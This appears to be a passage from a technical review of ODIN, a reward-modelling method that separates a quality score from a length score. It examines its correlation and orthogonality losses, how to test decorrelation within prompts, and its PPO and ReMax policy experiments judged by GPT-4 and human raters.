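The guarantee weakens quickly as the loss moves away from −1. Suppose the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a correlation of 0.95 with length. The loss is −0.95, but the two scores can still have a correlation as high as $\sqrt{1-0.95^2} = 0.31$. About 10% of the length score's variance is not linearly explained by length, and if that remainder reflects quality, the developers discard it.

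To see the loss at work, take the chosen responses from a batch of four pairs, with invented scores:

| Response | Tokens | Length score $r^{L}$ | Quality score $r^{Q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 300 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 400 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The token counts differ from their mean of 250 by −150, −50, 50 and 150, and the squares of these differences sum to 50,000. The length scores differ from their mean of 0.6 by −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, with squares summing to 0.34. Multiplying the two sets of differences pairwise and adding gives 130, so

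$$\rho(r^{L}, L) = \frac{130}{\sqrt{50{,}000 \times 0.34}} = 0.997$$

The quality scores differ from their mean of 0.8 by 0.2, −0.6, 0 and 0.4. The squares of these differences sum to 0.56, and their products with the length differences sum to 60, so the correlation is $60/\sqrt{50{,}000 \times 0.56} = 0.359$. The length loss is $0.359 - 0.997 = -0.638$.

If the quality score of response D fell from 1.2 to 0.8, the products would sum to zero and the loss would drop to −0.997. D may well be the best answer of the four, but the length loss does not take that into account, so only the ranking loss pushes against lowering D's score.

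### What the batch correlation leaves unconstrained

The correlation is computed over a whole batch and is noisy when the batch is small. For two unrelated quantities measured on $n$ responses, the sample correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. Chen and colleagues train on eight GPUs with a batch size of 128. If that figure counts pairs across all the GPUs, each GPU holds 16 pairs, and a correlation computed on 16 responses would fluctuate by about 0.26. They gather the scores and lengths from every GPU and compute one correlation over the global batch, which cuts the fluctuation to about 0.09. Each GPU can treat the gathered scores as constants and compute its share of the gradient, because the score of one response doesn't depend on the others. Even a quality score unrelated to length would still have an average absolute correlation of about 0.07 in batches of this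 size, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect decorrelation is hard to reach with minibatches.

Chen and colleagues apply the length loss separately to the chosen and the rejected responses. This constrains the quality score within each group but not the difference between the groups. If the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones by $\Delta L$ on average and score higher by $\Delta r$, then pooling the two groups gives a covariance of $\Delta r\,\Delta L/4$ between score and length, even when the covariance within each group is zero. They don't discuss this choice, but it seems sensible because it lets the quality head score good answers higher without a penalty for their being longer on average.

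A more serious gap is that a batch mixes answers to different prompts, so $r^{Q}$ can have zero correlation with length across the batch and still favor longer answers to the same prompt. The ranking loss doesn't prevent this, because it ignores any shift in score that depends only on the prompt. Suppose typical answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens between prompts, and answers to any one prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens around the typical length. If $r^{Q}$ adds 0.002 points per token of the answer and subtracts about 0.0021 points per token of the prompt's typical length, the correlation across the batch is zero. The longer of two answers to the same prompt still gains 0.002 points for each extra token, and the policy learns only from comparing answers to the same prompt.

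A network could reach this solution without losing accuracy on the labels, but giving up the length bonus would reduce accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar after applying the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which is fitted across prompts. The correlation across prompts nearly vanished, while the average strength of the correlation within prompts slightly increased. They did not run this test on ODIN. Accuracy on pairs where the rejected response is longer would help show whether ODIN's quality head has the same problem, since those comparisons are within a prompt.

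### Orthogonal weights and weight normalisation

ODIN adds an orthogonality loss, the absolute value of the dot product of the two rows of weights:

$$\mathcal{L}^{O} = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

Chen and colleagues expect that when the rows are orthogonal, training will lead the backbone to represent length along $W_L$ and quality along $W_Q$, in separate subspaces. The orthogonality term alone can't determine the intended split. In the two-feature example, the intended and swapped splits both have a dot product of zero, and every orthogonal split of the same total lies on a circle whose diameter is the total weight vector. The length loss has to determine which of these splits the model learns.

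Orthogonal weights don't make the scores uncorrelated either. The covariance of the two scores is $W_Q\,\Sigma\,W_L^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the backbone's features, and it can be far from zero when the features are correlated. Suppose accurate answers tend to be longer, so that accuracy and length, each scaled to have a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.4. With the intended split, the quality score is pure accuracy, so its correlation with length is also 0.4. The correlation becomes zero if the quality row has a weight of −0.4 on length for every 1 on accuracy.

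The quality score then overcorrects by penalising the longer of two equally accurate answers, and the policy gets no credit for the extra accuracy that usually comes with length. The orthogonality loss discourages a negative weight on length, because that weight makes the rows overlap. Both losses can reach zero only if the backbone's features change, which is possible because Chen and colleagues train all of its parameters. But the feature that the quality row uses must then be uncorrelated with length, so the overcorrection would move into the backbone.

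One more point on the circle of orthogonal splits is $W_Q = 0$. Chen and colleagues note that this degenerate solution minimises both added losses. (Strictly, the correlation of a constant with anything is undefined, but code often adds a tiny number to the denominator and returns zero.) They guard against it with a technique that Salimans and Kingma introduced in *Weight Normalization* (2016), which writes a weight vector as

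$$W = \frac{g}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

The length of $W$ is then $g$ whatever $v$ is, so changing $v$ can turn the row but can't shrink it. Salimans and Kingma separated a vector's size from its direction to speed up convergence. In their method $g$ is also a parameter, so training can still shrink the row by lowering $g$. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they fix $g$. If they don't, shrinking either row would lower the orthogonality loss, which equals $g_Q\,g_L$ times the absolute cosine of the angle between the rows. The length loss wouldn't change, because multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't affect its correlations. Shrinking the quality row to zero would raise the ranking loss, because without $r^{Q}$ the model would have to predict preferences mostly from length.

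### One training step

The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L}^{R} + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y_w) + \lambda_L\,\mathcal{L}^{L}(x,y_l) + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}^{O}$$

with $\lambda_L = \lambda_O = 1$. In pseudocode, a training step looks like this:

```
W_Q = g_Q * v_Q / norm(v_Q)
W_L = g_L * v_L / norm(v_L)

for side in (chosen, rejected):
    h = backbone(prompt, response[side])
    rQ[side] = dot(W_Q, h)
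    rL[side] = dot(W_L, h)

margin  = rQ[chosen] + rL[chosen] - rQ[rejected] - rL[rejected]
ranking = -mean(log(sigmoid(margin)))

length_loss = 0
for side in (chosen, rejected):
    q, l, n = gather_from_all_gpus(rQ[side], rL[side], tokens[side])
    length_loss += abs(pearson(q, n)) - pearson(l, n)

orthogonality = abs(dot(W_Q, W_L))

loss = ranking + length_loss + orthogonality
update the backbone and both heads to reduce loss
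```

With these weights, the length terms are large compared with anything the quality head could gain by using length. The ranking loss starts at 0.69. Always favouring the longer response with the same confidence, which is right 66% of the time on the OpenAssistant test set, lowers it only to 0.64. A correlation of 0.05 between the quality score and length, in both the chosen and rejected groups, adds 0.10 to the loss. The length head can provide the same reduction in ranking loss without this penalty. Chen and colleagues say they reached these weights without excessive tuning. They report a single value of $\lambda_L$ and compare $\lambda_O = 1$ with $\lambda_O = 0$.

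The training data comes from OpenAssistant conversations. After removing the non-English ones, Chen and colleagues turned each ranked list of $k$ responses into all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, for a total of 22,065 pairs. Three passes through these pairs in batches of 128 take about 520 steps. For both ODIN and an ordinary reward model, they tried three learning rates and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy. This selection rule may work slightly against ODIN, because a model that still relies a little on length will look more accurate if the validation pairs have the same skew towards longer answers as the test set.

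For policy optimisation, the developers keep the backbone and $W_Q$ and discard $W_L$. The policy receives one number per response, $r^{Q}$, as it would from an ordinary reward model, so the reinforcement learning code has no new setting to tune, whereas a length penalty would add one. Chen and colleagues argue that the right size for a penalty depends on the covariance between reward and length, which keeps changing during training as the policy's responses change. The same objection applies to ODIN, because its training decorrelates the quality score from length on the OpenAssistant responses, and $W_Q$ stays fixed while the policy's responses become less like them.

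### What the shared backbone changes

ODIN and the product of experts train on the same sum of scores, so in both, a pair that the length component already explains gives the quality component only a weak push. They differ in how the length component comes to represent length, and in what it shares with the quality component:

| | Product of experts | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 7-billion-parameter main expert and a separate 560-million-parameter model | one 7-billion-parameter model with two output rows |
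| Supervision for length | none; relies on a small model with noisy input | token counts, through a correlation loss |
| Direct constraint on the quality score | none | near-zero correlation with length in each batch |
| Direction of the length effect | whichever the labels support | longer must score higher |
| Used to train the policy | main expert | quality row and backbone |

Separate networks can also be trained with explicit supervision. *CoLD* (2025) describes a reward model that scores individual steps of a mathematical solution and is trained jointly with a separate bias estimator. Training pushes the correlation between the reward model's scores and step length towards zero, and increases the bias estimator's squared correlation with length. Because this second correlation is squared, the bias estimator can learn that shorter steps are better, which ODIN's length head can't.

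Sharing a backbone saves memory and computation, but unlike using separate networks, it risks letting the length head's features influence the quality score. For $r^{L}$ to track the token count, the backbone has to represent length in $h$ in a form that a linear layer can extract, and the quality head takes the same vector as input. Requiring zero correlation between the quality score and length puts only one linear equation on the quality head's 4,096 weights, $W_Q\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, L) = 0$, or two if the chosen and rejected groups are counted separately. The length information stays in $h$, and the backbone can combine it with other features in any way that leaves the correlation at zero. For example, the quality score could rise and then fall with length, a pattern that correlation coefficients can miss.

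Concept erasure, which tries to remove a known attribute from a network's internal representation, uses a stricter standard. *LEACE* (2023) requires every entry of the vector to have zero covariance with the attribute, which here would mean 4,096 equations. When the attribute's value is known for every input, as length always is, the method subtracts the part of each entry that a linear regression on the attribute predicts. The same formula applied to a single score instead of the whole vector gives an ordinary linear length penalty with a slope of $\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$.

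Even under this stricter standard, a nonlinear predictor may still recover the attribute after linear erasure, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). The guarantee also holds on the data used to fit the erasure but not necessarily on new data. ODIN's quality row takes its input from a nonlinear backbone, so a loss that only controls a linear relationship leaves many ways for the quality score to depend on length nonlinearly.

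Li and colleagues make the same objection to Pearson-based methods, including ODIN, and constrain the hidden states instead of the score. They train a small auxiliary network to predict a bias attribute of the pair, such as relative length, from the backbone's hidden states for the two responses. They use its predictions to estimate an upper bound on the mutual information between the hidden states and the attribute, and train the reward model to lower that bound. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, linear or not, and is zero only when two quantities are independent. The predicted preference is computed from the hidden states, so it can't contain more information about length than they do, and removing length from them would remove it from the prediction too.

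The accuracy of the estimate depends on the auxiliary network, so Li and colleagues keep updating that network throughout training. Removing all information about relative length might also remove too much. Without any of it in its hidden states, a reward model would have difficulty detecting that one of two responses to an essay request was a single paragraph.

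## How far the quality score was decorrelated from length

ODIN's length loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and the token count across a batch towards zero. On held-out data, the correlation was nearly zero. But the quality score still ranks the longer of two answers higher in almost three quarters of test pairs, and it is unclear from the published figures whether those longer answers are better.

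### Almost no correlation on the test set

Chen and colleagues trained three reward models from Vicuna-7B on the same 22,065 OpenAssistant pairs: an ordinary model with one output, a two-head model with the length loss, and a two-head model with both the length loss and the orthogonality loss. They then scored the OpenAssistant test set, using only the quality output of the two-head models, and correlated the scores with the number of tokens:

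| Reward model | Pearson | Kendall | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 0.422 | 0.338 | 70.1% |
| Two heads, length loss only | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 70.1% |
| Two heads, length and orthogonality losses | −0.03 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 69.2% |

Nearly all of the reduction in correlation came from the length loss. Adding the orthogonality loss changed the Pearson correlation by 0.02 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Chen and colleagues don't report the test set size or confidence intervals, so differences this small may be noise. Other groups have since retrained ODIN on other data, and their results appear below alongside their own methods.

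The two rank correlations fell even though training constrained only the Pearson correlation. This rules out a quality score that rises consistently with length along a curve across the test set as a whole.

The ordinary model's Kendall coefficient (0.422) is larger than its Spearman coefficient (0.338), which is unusual. If scores and lengths followed a bivariate normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.451, Kendall's coefficient would be $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.451) = 0.30$ and Spearman's would be $\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(0.451/2) = 0.43$. The printed values are close to these in reverse order, so the two columns may have been swapped in this row. This is only a guess, because the printed order is mathematically possible and the row below has the usual order. A swap would not change the result, since both coefficients fall to about zero.

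Always picking the longer answer would be right on 66% of these test pairs, so keeping 70.1% accuracy without any help from length would be an achievement. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality output makes better use of the answers' content. This assumes that the quality output no longer relies on length when it compares two answers to the same prompt, which their other test gives reason to doubt.

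### Accuracy still depends on which answer is longer

Chosen-longer and rejected-longer accuracy changed much less than the correlations did:

| Reward model | Chosen-longer accuracy | Rejected-longer accuracy | Gap | Pairs where the longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 points | 78% |
| Two heads, length loss only | 83.3% | 44.8% | 38.5 points | 74% |
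| Two heads, length and orthogonality losses | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 points | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. A model scores the longer answer higher when it correctly ranks a pair whose chosen answer is longer, or misranks a pair whose rejected answer is longer. For the full method, this happens in 0.66 × 82.4% + 0.34 × 54.6% = 73% of pairs, while annotators preferred the longer answer in 66%. The ordinary model favours longer answers more often than the annotators did, and ODIN removes a little under half of that excess. On pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer, ODIN's quality score is still wrong more often than right.

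Overall accuracy barely moved because the changes on the two kinds of pairs roughly cancelled out. With the length loss alone, the model gained 5.5 points on pairs where the rejected response was longer and lost 3.5 on pairs where the chosen response was longer, which are about twice as common. Subtracting a small length penalty from an ordinary reward model's scores would produce the same kind of trade without the model learning anything new about content.

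The remaining gap could be legitimate, because longer answers in OpenAssistant may be better more often than not. Zhao and colleagues raise this possibility as a limitation of their own work on length bias, noting that people often rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief one and that users sometimes ask for long answers. A Pearson correlation of exactly zero may therefore be the wrong target.

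A scorer that ignores length could still agree with annotators much more often on chosen-longer pairs than on rejected-longer pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer answer is truly better in 75% of pairs, and annotators mark the wrong answer in 20% of pairs regardless of length. They then choose the longer answer in 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of pairs, about the share in OpenAssistant. A scorer that always identified the better answer would agree with the annotators on 0.60/0.65 = 92% of chosen-longer pairs and 0.20/0.35 = 57% of rejected-longer pairs. This 35-point gap is nearly as large as ODIN's.

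Alternatively, the quality output may still use length as a shortcut when it compares two answers to one prompt. The 45.4% accuracy on rejected-longer pairs suggests that it does. If neither the annotators' errors nor the scorer's depend on length, a scorer that judges only quality can fall below 50% on those pairs only if annotators mislabel more than about 22% of all pairs. That much noise is possible, because people often disagree about open-ended answers. If annotators also favour length for its own sake, the labels cannot show whether the quality output uses length as a shortcut.

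So the split can't show how much of the remaining preference for longer answers is deserved. It is also unclear how a score can be uncorrelated with length and still favour the longer answer in 73% of pairs.

### A curve with no correlation

As noted earlier, a dependence that changes direction can escape all three correlation coefficients. Take four answers to one prompt, again with invented scores:

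| Tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The lengths differ from their mean of 250 tokens by −150, −50, 50 and 150, and the mean score is zero. Multiplying each difference by the corresponding score gives −75, 25, −25 and 75, which sum to zero, so the Pearson correlation is zero. The Spearman and Kendall correlations are also zero. But length still determines the score completely, because the score's correlation with the squared distance from 250 tokens is exactly 1.

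During policy optimisation, this score would still affect answer length. A policy that usually writes 300 tokens would gain a full point by writing 400, but it would have to cut its answers to 100 tokens to gain as much by shortening them. The average relationship over the test set is flat, but the policy responds to the slope near the answers it already writes. ODIN's published figures can't rule out such a curve, but they aren't evidence for one either, because a symmetrical U would not favour the longer answer in most pairs.

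### A preference for length within each prompt

The other way to hide a length effect, the cancellation across prompts described earlier, fits ODIN's figures better. In an example with two prompts, answers of 50 and 150 tokens to the first prompt score 1 and 2, and answers of 350 and 450 tokens to the second score 2/3 and 5/3. Within each prompt, the score rises by one point for 100 extra tokens. Across all four answers, the lengths differ from their mean by −200, −100, 100 and 200, and the scores differ from theirs by −1/3, 2/3, −2/3 and 1/3. The products of these differences sum to zero, so the Pearson correlation is zero. The two rank correlations are also zero.

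The covariance of score and length splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, L) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r, L \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[L\mid x]\big)$$

The first part is the covariance between score and length among answers to the same prompt $x$, averaged over prompts. The second is the covariance between each prompt's average score and its average answer length. In the example, they are +25 and −25. Only the first part pushes the policy toward longer answers.

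Bradley–Terry training does nothing to stop the second part from cancelling the first, because a constant $c(x)$ added to every answer to prompt $x$ drops out of the loss. Start with a score that consists of nothing but length, 0.5 points plus one point per 100 tokens, and add a constant to both answers to the second prompt:

| Constant added for the second prompt | Scores, first prompt | Scores, second prompt | Pearson correlation, all four answers | Loss per pair if the longer answer was chosen |
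|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| −10/3 | 1, 2 | 2/3, 5/3 | 0 | 0.31 |
| −5 | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −0.71 | 0.31 |

The same pure length bonus looks like a perfect length bias, no bias, or a bias towards short answers, depending on a per-prompt constant $c(x)$ that the preference data can't determine. The constant doesn't affect the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective either, because the factor $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$ multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

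In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study reward models used to filter training data, where developers keep the highest-scoring answers from a pool that covers many prompts. They note that shifting one prompt's offset changes which answers are kept.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also show that these offsets matter in real reward models. They took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and kept the top 30% of all the answers by score. Then they subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt, which removes much of the offset and preserves every ranking within a prompt. This replaced between 23% and 50% of the kept answers, depending on the reward model. The average helpfulness rating of the kept answers fell for all six open models, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, so the offsets contain information about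 which prompts have good answers. The paper does not study length, but any statistic that pools answers to different prompts, such as ODIN's correlations, also depends on the offsets.

Lamparth and colleagues' test of *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* covered two sets of prompts and five reward models, four of them state-of-the-art. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four state-of-the-art models ended with negative correlations, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended with positive correlations within prompts, and these were larger than before for the four state-of-the-art models.

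ODIN's two tables suggest that something similar happened there, though this has to be inferred because Chen and colleagues don't report a within-prompt correlation. Every test pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, so Kendall's coefficient within prompts is the share of pairs where the longer answer scores higher minus the share where it scores lower. It is about 0.56 for the ordinary model and 0.46 for the full method, assuming that the accuracy split, like the overall accuracies, uses only the quality output, and ignoring pairs of equal length. Across the whole test set, the full method's coefficient is 0.008. The coefficient can be much lower across the whole set than within prompts if prompts that tend to get long answers also tend to get lower scores, a pattern that could come from offsets like those in the table above.

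By this estimate, the association between score and length fell by about a fifth within prompts and almost disappeared across prompts. Some of the remaining within-prompt coefficient of 0.46 may reflect real quality, and the annotators' labels have a coefficient of 0.32 by the same calculation. The near-zero correlations across prompts don't show how much of it reflects quality, because offsets could have produced them however the quality score relates to length within a prompt.

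### What a fair test would measure

A test of decorrelation should start with comparisons within a prompt. The simplest test subtracts each prompt's average score and average length from its answers and correlates what is left, which removes any constant offset between prompts. In the example with two prompts, the remaining lengths are −50 and 50 and the remaining scores −0.5 and 0.5 for each prompt, so the correlation is 1 whatever the offset. For the same reason, Lamparth and colleagues give a centred measure of how much a reward relies on length. The per-prompt correlations that Singhal and colleagues computed in 2023 are also unaffected by offsets.

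Besides the overall correlation between length and reward, a paper can easily report how often the reward model prefers the longest answer. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on building synthetic training data, reports both for 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The correlation over all the answers is 0.31, and the reward model prefers the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes from these figures that length is not the dominant factor, which seems fair, though choosing without regard to length would pick the longest answer only 20% of the time.

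Even a small within-prompt correlation between score and length can substantially favor longer answers, because the correlation doesn't measure how much the score rises per token. That slope is the correlation times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by that of the lengths. With standard deviations of 2 points and 200 tokens, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to 0.0005 points per token. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy would then make an answer about 2.7 times as likely as one of equal quality that is 100 tokens shorter.

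Curved effects need a different check, such as sorting answers into narrow bands by how much longer or shorter they are than the average answer to their prompt, then plotting the average score in each band. A U shape would be obvious on this plot. The bands should extend to lengths well beyond those in the preference data, since policy training tends to push answers toward such lengths.

None of these measures distinguishes a deserved preference for longer answers from a shortcut. The test should include the accuracy split and the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer, but the split has the same limitation. Accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length would help, because length can't contribute much there. If ODIN's quality output measures content quality better than an ordinary reward model does, it should be more accurate on those pairs, whereas a hidden length penalty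 would leave accuracy on them about the same.

The most direct test would change an answer's length while keeping its quality fixed. This could mean padding the answer with repetition, or condensing it without dropping any information, and comparing the scores of the two versions. A scorer that rewards thoroughness rather than length should not score the padded version higher. It is hard to ensure that the edit leaves quality unchanged, since most readers would think a repetitive answer is worse than a concise one.

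Finally, the test should use data that was not used for training or fitting. Fein and colleagues corrected reward models for length with a linear probe, a simple predictor fitted to the network's internal state, then tested them on RewardBench 2, which they had not used for fitting. The correction made one model's length bias worse, raising the Spearman correlation between score and length from 0.369 to 0.441. ODIN's test set comes from the same collection of conversations as its training pairs, so it is an easier test than scoring the responses a policy produces after hundreds of updates.

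## Training a policy on the quality score alone

After training the reward model, developers drop the length component and optimise the policy against what remains. The closed-form optimum given earlier shows what this changes. For two answers to the same prompt, it fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^{\star}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{\star}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r^{Q} + \Delta r^{L}}{\beta}\right)$$

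Here $\Delta r^{Q}$ and $\Delta r^{L}$ are the differences between the two answers in the quality and length components. Dropping the length component removes $\Delta r^{L}$ from the exponent.

### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the SFT model is equally likely to write either of two answers. Their quality scores are equal, but the longer answer's length score is 0.2 points higher. The optimal policy for the sum of the two scores is $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to write the longer answer, while the optimal policy for the quality score alone is equally likely to write either. If the shorter answer's quality score were 0.1 points higher, the first policy would still be 2.7 times as likely to write the longer answer, but the second would be 2.7 times as likely to write the shorter one.

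This assumes that the quality component contains no length bonus. If a quarter of the bonus stayed in it, the longer of two equally good answers would still be about 1.6 times as likely as the shorter one.

The same formula roughly estimates how much longer a policy's answers become. Suppose the SFT model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with standard deviation $s$, longer answers are no better than shorter ones, and the reward adds $a$ points per token. The optimal policy's average length is then $a s^2/\beta$ tokens above the SFT model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 50$ tokens, a bonus of 0.2 points per 100 tokens increases the average length by 50 tokens.

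Dropping the length component also changes the scale of the reward. Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, the quality scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the length scores have a standard deviation of 0.75, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 1.25. Training on the quality score alone therefore makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, as if $\beta$ had risen from 0.1 to 0.125. To restore the old balance, developers would have to lower $\beta$ to 0.08.

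Shrinking the reward's scale shortens answers even when the reward is just as biased. If training had split the length bonus evenly between the two heads, as in the earlier example, dropping one head would cut the growth in length from 50 tokens to 25 without separating length from quality. Shorter answers at a fixed $\beta$ are therefore poor evidence that a method works. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that papers on bias mitigation report the reward's scale before and after the correction, because two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. Shen and colleagues normalise the scores before PPO uses them, which should remove most of the change in scale. Chen and colleagues don't report the scale of ODIN's quality score, but they train policies at many values of $\beta$ and compare all of them.

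### ODIN's policy experiments

The policy starts from Vicuna-7B, like the reward model, and trains on 7,494 prompts from OpenAssistant. A run makes three passes through them in batches of 32, for 702 updates. With PPO this takes about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Chen and colleagues also use ReMax, a simpler algorithm that does without PPO's second network for predicting rewards. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer $y$ by random sampling and another, $\bar y$, by always taking the most probable next token. The update raises or lowers the probability of $y$ in proportion to

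$$\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,\bar y), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The answer $y$ and the policy's default answer $\bar y$ are to the same prompt, so any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. But a length bonus leaves the term $a\,(L(y) - L(\bar y))$, which pushes the policy towards answers longer than its default. A quality score would have the same effect if it favoured the longer answer within each prompt, even if it were uncorrelated with length across prompts.

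The values of $\beta$ in these runs lie between 0.001 and 0.02, far below the 0.1 in the example. At $\beta = 0.01$, a bonus of 0.2 points would make the longer answer almost 500 million times as likely at the optimum. A few hundred small updates can't have come close to that, so the closed form shows the direction of training but doesn't predict the final policies.

To judge the policies, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each one's answers with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts from the test set of LIMA, a small instruction-following dataset. GPT-4 rated both answers from 1 to 10, twice, with the order swapped the second time to offset its preference for one position. To count as the winner, an answer had to win one of the two comparisons and at least tie the other. The summary figure is

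$$\text{Win Score} = 50 + 100\times\frac{n_{\mathrm{win}} - n_{\mathrm{lose}}}{n}$$

A policy with 150 wins, 60 losses and 90 ties scores 80, while its win rate is 65% if each tie counts as half a win. The score isn't a percentage, and it is twice as far from 50 as the win rate.

### Comparing along a front

GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and here it is instructed to rate the "level of details" along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A policy could raise its win score by writing more. Chen and colleagues therefore plot each policy's win score against the average length of its answers and compare methods along the Pareto front. A policy is on its method's front if no other policy from that method scores higher without writing longer answers. One method beats another if its front is higher at the same length.

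For each run, Chen and colleagues prioritised three checkpoints: step 500, the last step, and the one with the highest reward on held-out prompts. They searched more settings for the baselines, PPO and ReMax with the ordinary reward model, than for ODIN. For PPO, they used three learning rates, three limits on the size of each update, four values of $\beta$, three batch sizes for the answers collected between updates, and three settings for reward clipping, which caps the score at a fixed value. This gives 324 combinations, but they did not finish all the runs with the smallest $\beta$. The baseline fronts also include runs with a length penalty.

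The tuning helped somewhat, but no simple rule emerged. A larger $\beta$ kept answers short and lowered the win score, because the policy stayed close to Vicuna. Tighter limits on PPO's updates raised the front by about 2.5 points without reward clipping, but with clipping the effect was irregular. Clipping at a suitable threshold helped both PPO and ReMax, but clipping too hard stopped ReMax from learning well. The right threshold depends on the reward's scale, so developers who drop a component may have to retune the threshold. According to Chen and colleagues, ODIN needs neither clipping nor a length penalty.

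For both PPO and ReMax, ODIN's front was above the corresponding baseline's at every average length from 210 tokens upward. Chen and colleagues make no such claim for shorter answers, arguing that an average below 210 may be a sign of poor quality, since Vicuna averages 220. That is plausible, but it leaves out the lengths at which a method for reducing verbosity might help most. The reward model with the orthogonality loss produced better policies than the one without it.

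Some of the difference could be luck. With the 150 wins, 60 losses and 90 ties above, the standard error of the win score is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 2.5-point gain from tighter PPO updates. A front also keeps only the highest points, which are high partly because of luck. If the errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good policies would look about 8 points better than it is. In the main comparison this favours the baselines, which had more runs to choose from, so ODIN's lead is more convincing than it would be with equal budgets. Chen and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds.

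### Why the length penalty did worse

The obvious alternative to ODIN is to keep the ordinary reward model and subtract $\alpha$ points per token during policy optimisation. Chen and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ with ReMax, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and four with PPO, from 0.00005 to 0.001. The penalty raised the front for both algorithms, but less than ODIN did. The PPO comparison covers average lengths of roughly 185 to 220 tokens, so much of it lies in the region they consider suspect.

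They offer two explanations. The first is that a fixed $\alpha$ goes out of date as the policy's answers change, but this is also true of ODIN's fixed quality head. The second is that a linear penalty removes only linear correlation, whereas ODIN's training also eliminated the rank correlations.

The second explanation is doubtful. At the minimum of ODIN's length loss, where $r^{L} = c + kL(y)$ as shown earlier, the quality score is

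$$r^{Q}(x,y) = r(x,y) - kL(y) - c$$

where $r$ is the total score. Training on $r^{Q}$ would then be exactly the same as training on $r$ with a penalty of $k$ points per token. The advantage would have to come from $r$ being a better score to correct than the ordinary reward model's, or from $k$ being a better penalty than any $\alpha$ in the search.

Training on ODIN's quality score may differ from training on an ordinary reward model's score with a length penalty, or it may amount to much the same thing. Length explains many of the preference pairs an ordinary reward model trains on, so the model learns less from them about anything else, and a penalty applied afterwards can't restore what it never learned. ODIN's length head accounts for some of those pairs during training, which may lead the quality head to learn more from the content. However, the accuracy figures in the previous section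 look much like those of an ordinary model with a small length penalty.

The search may also have stopped at too small a penalty. By the slope formula in the previous section, the ordinary model's correlation of 0.451 means that the largest penalty, 0.001 per token, would cancel the slope only if the standard deviation of length was at least 451 tokens for each point of standard deviation in the scores. PPO's answers are capped at 512 tokens and average about 220, so the standard deviation of their length is at most about 250 tokens. Chen and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores, but if their standard deviation was around one point, the largest penalty removed only part of the bias.

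*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* found the penalty to be a strong baseline when the reward model has a strong length bias, as the ordinary model here does. When Zhao and colleagues retrained both methods on newer models, ODIN again did better, by one to two points of length-controlled win rate when the reward model picked the best of eight answers.

### Human raters at matched length

Chen and colleagues then took the best policies from the fronts and paired each ODIN policy with a length-penalty policy of about the same average length. The five pairs were ReMax policies at 230, 245 and 260 tokens and PPO policies at 230 and 240 tokens. Both GPT-4 and people judged every pair.

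The human raters were eight college students, who chose the better of two answers or rated them similar. Each comparison used 60 prompts from the LIMA test set, and the answers appeared in random order. The raters were instructed to judge whether an answer does what the user meant, is easy to follow, keeps to the question, and is brief. For brevity, they were told to avoid rewarding "repetitive or overly detailed content", which is almost the opposite of the instruction for GPT-4 to rate the level of detail.

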